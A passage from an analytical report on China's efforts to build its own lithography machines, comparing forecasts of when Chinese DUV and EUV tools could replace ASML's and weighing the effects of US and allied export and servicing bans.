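China's lag in manufacturing will matter more as American designers move to 3 nm and 2 nm chips. Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have, David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times. SMIC may still fit 20% more transistors into the same area with its N+4 process, but its chips would remain far less dense than those made with TSMC's 3 nm process. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in late 2024 that the ban on exporting EUV lithography machines to China would put the country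 10 to 15 years behind, according to TrendForce.

### A forecast from ASML's history

The most careful public forecast of when China will replace ASML's machines with its own puts immersion DUV in the mid-2030s and EUV in the late 2030s. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in June 2026 with the publication The Substrate. The dates are for large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines, making 7 nm chips with immersion DUV and 5 nm chips with EUV.

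The forecast adds the time the same development took elsewhere to a Chinese starting date. One version uses the history of the whole industry, while the other matches China's best machine to an old ASML model and counts forward from there.

| Milestone | What the gap measures | Gap | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, 7 nm | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 years | Founding of the toolmaker SMEE, 2002 | 2032 |
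| Immersion, 7 nm | ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 27 years | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| Immersion, 7 nm | ASML's 2007 machines to the NXT:1980i (2015) | 8 years | Immersion prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| Immersion, 7 nm | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 11 years | Immersion prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Industry's EUV consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 years | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
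| EUV, 5 nm | The same | 23 years | Huawei's push into chipmaking, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, 5 nm | ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 12 years | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, 5 nm | ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 14 years | EUV prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The rows all rest on one company's experience, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Small choices also change the dates. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and that the first commercial chips came in 2019. If China's prototype is matched to that one, the same 18-year gap would put China's first commercial chips in 2043.

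The immersion dates may also be too late because Chinese toolmakers can aim directly for 7 nm. They already have customers who want to make 7 nm chips, whereas nobody was trying to make them in 2007. The industry reached 7 nm one generation at a time, and ASML improved its machines to match.

The AI Futures Project treats its dates as a starting point and lists several reasons to adjust them. China knows which approaches worked, so it can skip failed ones such as the liquid xenon ASML tried before settling on tin for its EUV light source. It can hire former ASML employees, steal designs and take apart the machines it has bought. It has large state funds, including a third national chip fund of about $48 billion, and AI could speed up the software and simulation work. CSIS adds that China may not follow the route from DUV to EUV. Researchers at Tsinghua University, for example, want to produce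 EUV light with a particle accelerator, although that remains an academic project.

However, ASML could rely on suppliers that already led the world, such as Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for even ordinary DUV machines, and have barely begun research on EUV resist. Chinese chipmakers have also avoided Chinese lithography machines. An executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its fab.

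### Faster forecasts

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in a March 2026 interview that China would "for sure" make fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030. He thought it might build about 100 a year, though he called that number a shot in the dark. He also expected China to have a few working EUV machines by then. UBS expects China to build immersion machines in high volume within two to five years and thinks EUV is unlikely within ten years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

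These forecasts are closer to the AI Futures Project's than they seem. If China builds 100 immersion machines in 2030 and chipmakers use them for 28 nm chips, Patel and UBS will have been right, but the AI Futures Project's milestone will still be some time away. The forecasts for EUV hardly differ. Patel says ASML took five to seven years to get from machines that worked in the lab to mass production in a fab. Adding that to 2030 gives 2035 to 2037, and the AI Futures Project's earliest date is 2037.

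In 2019 CSET forecast that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, and that forecast has held up so far.

### From prototype to production tool

Former ASML engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025, as part of a government project that Huawei helps to coordinate. The machine produces EUV light but had not made any working chips when Reuters described it in December 2025. The Chinese government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

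The engineers used parts salvaged from older ASML machines, along with restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk. The optics are the main weakness, because the team can't get mirrors as good as Zeiss's. Salvaged parts may be enough for one prototype, but a factory that builds dozens of machines a year needs a steady supply of identical parts.

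A prototype EUV light source can be far too weak for a useful machine. In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt source, claiming that 90% of its parts are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, and a group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. An ASML machine processes about 220 wafers an hour, so if speed fell in proportion to power, a 15-watt machine would process five or six.

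Besides having enough power, a production machine has to line up each layer with the last to within a few nanometres, work at high speed, and keep doing both for months between repairs. 최 reports in *중국 다음 굴기는 EUV...'中 맨해튼 프로젝트' 재조명* that JPMorgan's analysts made a similar point about immersion machines. They said building a handful is very different from building ones that maintain their yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

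Chinese announcements rarely include those figures, and the people making them have reasons to exaggerate. Local governments and companies use reported breakthroughs to compete for Beijing's money, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thinks China may also want to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. He says he has yet to hear of mass production on a DUV machine that drew attention in China a few years ago (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

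### The first Chinese immersion machines

The Chinese immersion machines reported in July 2026 matter more than the EUV prototype because they are going to chipmakers. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. It has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a startup with links to Huawei. These details come from anonymous sources in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The story describes the production as "mass producing", but the source for that description also said the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's.

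Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by the end of July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Fabs are now testing whether the machines work on a production line.

The machine reportedly prints the features of a 28 nm chip in one exposure and can reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. Aishengna hasn't published the machine's speed or alignment error, so outsiders can't judge how useful it is. If all 20 of the 2027 machines matched an NXT:1980i, they could process 30,000 to 50,000 advanced wafers a month, assuming, as before, 48 to 80 exposures per wafer and 60% of maximum output. That is more than Nikkei's estimate of China's entire output. If each machine did a tenth as much, the total would be only 3,000 to 5,000, and poor alignment could make even those wafers unusable at 7 nm.

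The plan for 20 machines may also fall behind schedule. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components still come from Japan and that supplier delays limited the 2026 total to about five machines. New export controls could cut off the Japanese parts.

The reports shouldn't change the AI Futures Project's forecast much. The project had already assumed that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembled ASML's machines of 2007, and that a production model in 2027 would resemble the NXT:1950i of 2009. The July news suggests China is on that schedule. After the NXT:1950i, ASML took another six years to introduce the NXT:1980i.

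### Etching and deposition

China is replacing other tools much faster. Chinese suppliers accounted for 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to China's chip industry association. Their share was above 40% in etching and thin-film deposition and 25% in measurement. In lithography it was 18%, mostly machines for older chips and packaging. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times its revenue for all of 2020.

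A fab can adopt a new etching machine more easily, because it can try the machine on one undemanding step, keep its old machines for the rest and expand from there. It can also choose among several Chinese suppliers. YMTC, the flash memory maker, bought about half its equipment from the United States before US restrictions hit it in 2022, and is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce.

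These shares measure money, so they don't show how many Chinese tools can handle the hardest steps of making a 7 nm chip. Still, the trend supports the view of Nicholas Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, who told ChinaTalk that lithography will be the last tool China replaces. If he is right, the American lead in etching and deposition tools will limit Chinese output much less some years before the same happens to ASML's lead in lithography.

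### Whether tightening would backfire

In a May 2026 Reuters interview quoted in Global Times' *ASML chief warns tighter China restrictions would speed rival tools*, ASML chief Fouquet argued that tighter restrictions would lead China to develop rival tools sooner. He asked how long it would take you to make a garden if someone put you in a desert and told you there would be no more food. He told the Financial Times in September that some restrictions serve legitimate security purposes but excessive ones create desperation, according to Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China*. Fouquet has a financial interest in this argument, since ASML would lose a lot of money under a ban, but it could still be right.

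Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The Chinese association's figure for 2025 is higher, at 35%, and it isn't clear why. Both sources show rapid growth in the years when the US tightened its rules, and YMTC's case suggests that the rules caused some of that growth.

A ban could also give Aishengna customers who will run real wafers on a new machine and help to fix it. Chinese lithography companies have lacked such customers more than anything else. The AI Futures Project notes that a Chinese fab that can get an ASML machine nearly always does better to use it. The pseudonymous lithography engineer Lithos Graphein told the Hindustan Times that if servicing were banned, the unserviced machines would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart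 and collect their data.

The usual reply is that China was already trying to replace these tools. It founded SMEE in 2002 to build lithography machines, and made EUV a goal in its 2015 industrial plan, four years before the Dutch blocked the first sale. Since the end of 2025 it has required new fab capacity to use at least 50% Chinese equipment, which gives Chinese toolmakers customers whatever the US does. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out, according to IO+. Chinese engineers can also study any machine ASML sells to China.

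This shows that China would keep trying without a ban, but a ban could still make it try harder. The extra effort would have to be enormous for China to end up with more machines than it would have had without one. If China would otherwise have imported 90 a year from 2028 to 2034, a ban would deprive it of 630 machines, and Chinese companies would have to build an extra 630 to make up for them. If imports would have fallen to 30 a year, they would have to build an extra 210. Neither is likely for machines that can make 7 nm chips, given Aishengna's current plans.

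A ban is therefore unlikely to raise China's chip output over the next several years. The larger risk comes later. If China has its own lithography industry by 2033 instead of 2036, it would be free of Western pressure three years sooner and could sell its machines abroad. Bernstein's analysts thought the April version of the MATCH Act could freeze China's advanced capacity at its current level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. That version restricted servicing more than the one Congress now seems likely to pass.

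### Lost research income and ordinary chips

Sales to China also help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. On the rough assumption that toolmakers spend about 15% of revenue on research, losing $10 billion a year in sales would cut their research budgets by $1.5 billion a year.

ASML could probably replace much of the loss while demand stays this high. It expects €43–45 billion of sales in 2026, about a fifth of them in China. An analyst cited by Reuters estimated that the new rules would lower its sales by only a single-digit percentage, and Fouquet expects the industry to be short of supply for the foreseeable future. The loss would hurt more in a downturn, when toolmakers have fewer other buyers.

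The threat to ordinary chips is more credible. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, according to the Hindustan Times, and it couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines. Supplies of older memory chips would also suffer, and memory is already scarce.

China could protect its AI chip production by moving machines from older production lines. On the earlier estimates, making 20,000 advanced wafers a month takes only 8 to 13 of the more than 300 immersion machines. In the short run, a ban on new machines could therefore reduce carmakers' chip supply more than Huawei's. Fabs in other countries could build more 28 nm capacity, but that would take years and their chips would probably cost more.

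### What the delay is worth

Patel thinks delaying China favours the United States if AI soon becomes very valuable. American companies would earn large returns on their data centres, spend the money on more chips and pull further ahead. But if progress or profits come slowly, China has time to build a complete supply chain and eventually outproduce everyone else.

Critics have a stronger argument that a ban on new immersion machines may not limit China's AI chip production until China tries to go well beyond its target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month, perhaps in the 2030s. Meeting that target would take an estimated 40 to 66 machines, and China already has enough. By the time it needs more, Chinese-made machines may be ready. The ban would have drawbacks from the first year, but most of its benefit would come late and briefly, if at all.

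Servicing is the main exception, because immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. A strict servicing ban could therefore reduce output within a year or two. But lawmakers have softened the bill's servicing ban, and Chinese fabs already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running.

Supporters reply that advanced chip production is growing too fast to judge a ban by today's needs. Brown thinks China could approach American output within ten years if imports continue and other conditions favour it. He told ChinaTalk that it's a mistake to ask only whether China overtakes the US, since a larger American lead is better than a smaller one. He also wants Washington to keep its leverage, and it has very little over chips that China makes with its own tools.

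That argument can also support selling the machines. As long as Chinese fabs depend on ASML, Western governments can threaten to stop deliveries or servicing, but they lose that threat once they carry it out. In 2025 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggested tighter DUV controls as a possible response to Chinese limits on rare earths, according to Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*. A permanent American ban would take that option away from Europe. But the threat will weaken as Chinese machines improve, even if no one carries it out.

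### Retaliation and allied consent

China has shown it can retaliate effectively. It announced controls on rare earths in April and October 2025, then agreed to a 12-month suspension, according to The Independent's *European Union welcomes suspension of China's rare earth controls*. In return, the US suspended its affiliates rule.

In July 2026 China cut off exports of dual-use materials to 14 European companies. One of them, the German coatings firm Sindlhauser, is in ASML's supply chain and could go out of business within months, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*. China was apparently responding to European sanctions over Russia rather than to controls on chipmaking tools. But officials think Beijing has been mapping Western supply chains and chose Sindlhauser because of its link to ASML.

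Brown thinks a ban on lithography machines is less likely than other measures to start a crisis, because its effects are gradual. That is plausible for a ban on new machines but less convincing for a ban on servicing, since a fab would quickly lose production if its machines stopped working.

The restrictions also depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, has said "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission wants Congress to drop the bill. The US could probably force ASML to comply because the company depends on American parts, but Dutch and Japanese officials would still have to license exports, investigate diversion and watch for the theft of designs. They may do less of this for a policy they opposed.

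Washington has also weakened its case by asking ASML to give up as much as $9 billion in sales while letting Nvidia sell H200s to China. A Dutch official could reasonably ask why the Netherlands should bear the cost of slowing Chinese chip production when the US is willing to sell China finished chips. American supporters of the bill often oppose the H200 sales too, but they don't control both policies.

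### Evidence that would decide between the positions

SMIC's yields would show how much of its difficulty comes from inexperience. If it gets 60% of 400 mm² dies to work within two or three years without new foreign tools, inexperience was a large part of the problem. If yields stay near 40%, its tools are probably holding it back. Teardowns can't measure yield, so outsiders would have to infer it from wafer and chip counts.

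The best sign of progress in lithography would be finished wafers that SMIC, Hua Hong or CXMT made on Aishengna machines, with figures for speed and yield. Tom's Hardware also suggests watching whether Aishengna delivers anything close to 20 machines in 2027 and whether the EUV prototype exposes a wafer before 2028. If SMIC uses dozens of Chinese machines on the critical layers of 7 nm chips by 2030, the AI Futures Project's dates are too late. Its forecast would look right if Chinese machines are still printing only the easier layers of 28 nm chips in 2030.

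Comparing Chinese fabs would help test the argument that restrictions backfire by pushing them to switch to Chinese tools. Fabs that make older chips can still buy almost any American etching or deposition tool, while SMIC and YMTC can't. If restrictions drive the switch, SMIC and YMTC should be switching much faster. If the unrestricted fabs are switching just as quickly, Chinese policy is probably the main cause, and a tighter ban would do little to speed the switch. Purchasing records for individual fabs would be better evidence than the national averages that both sides quote.
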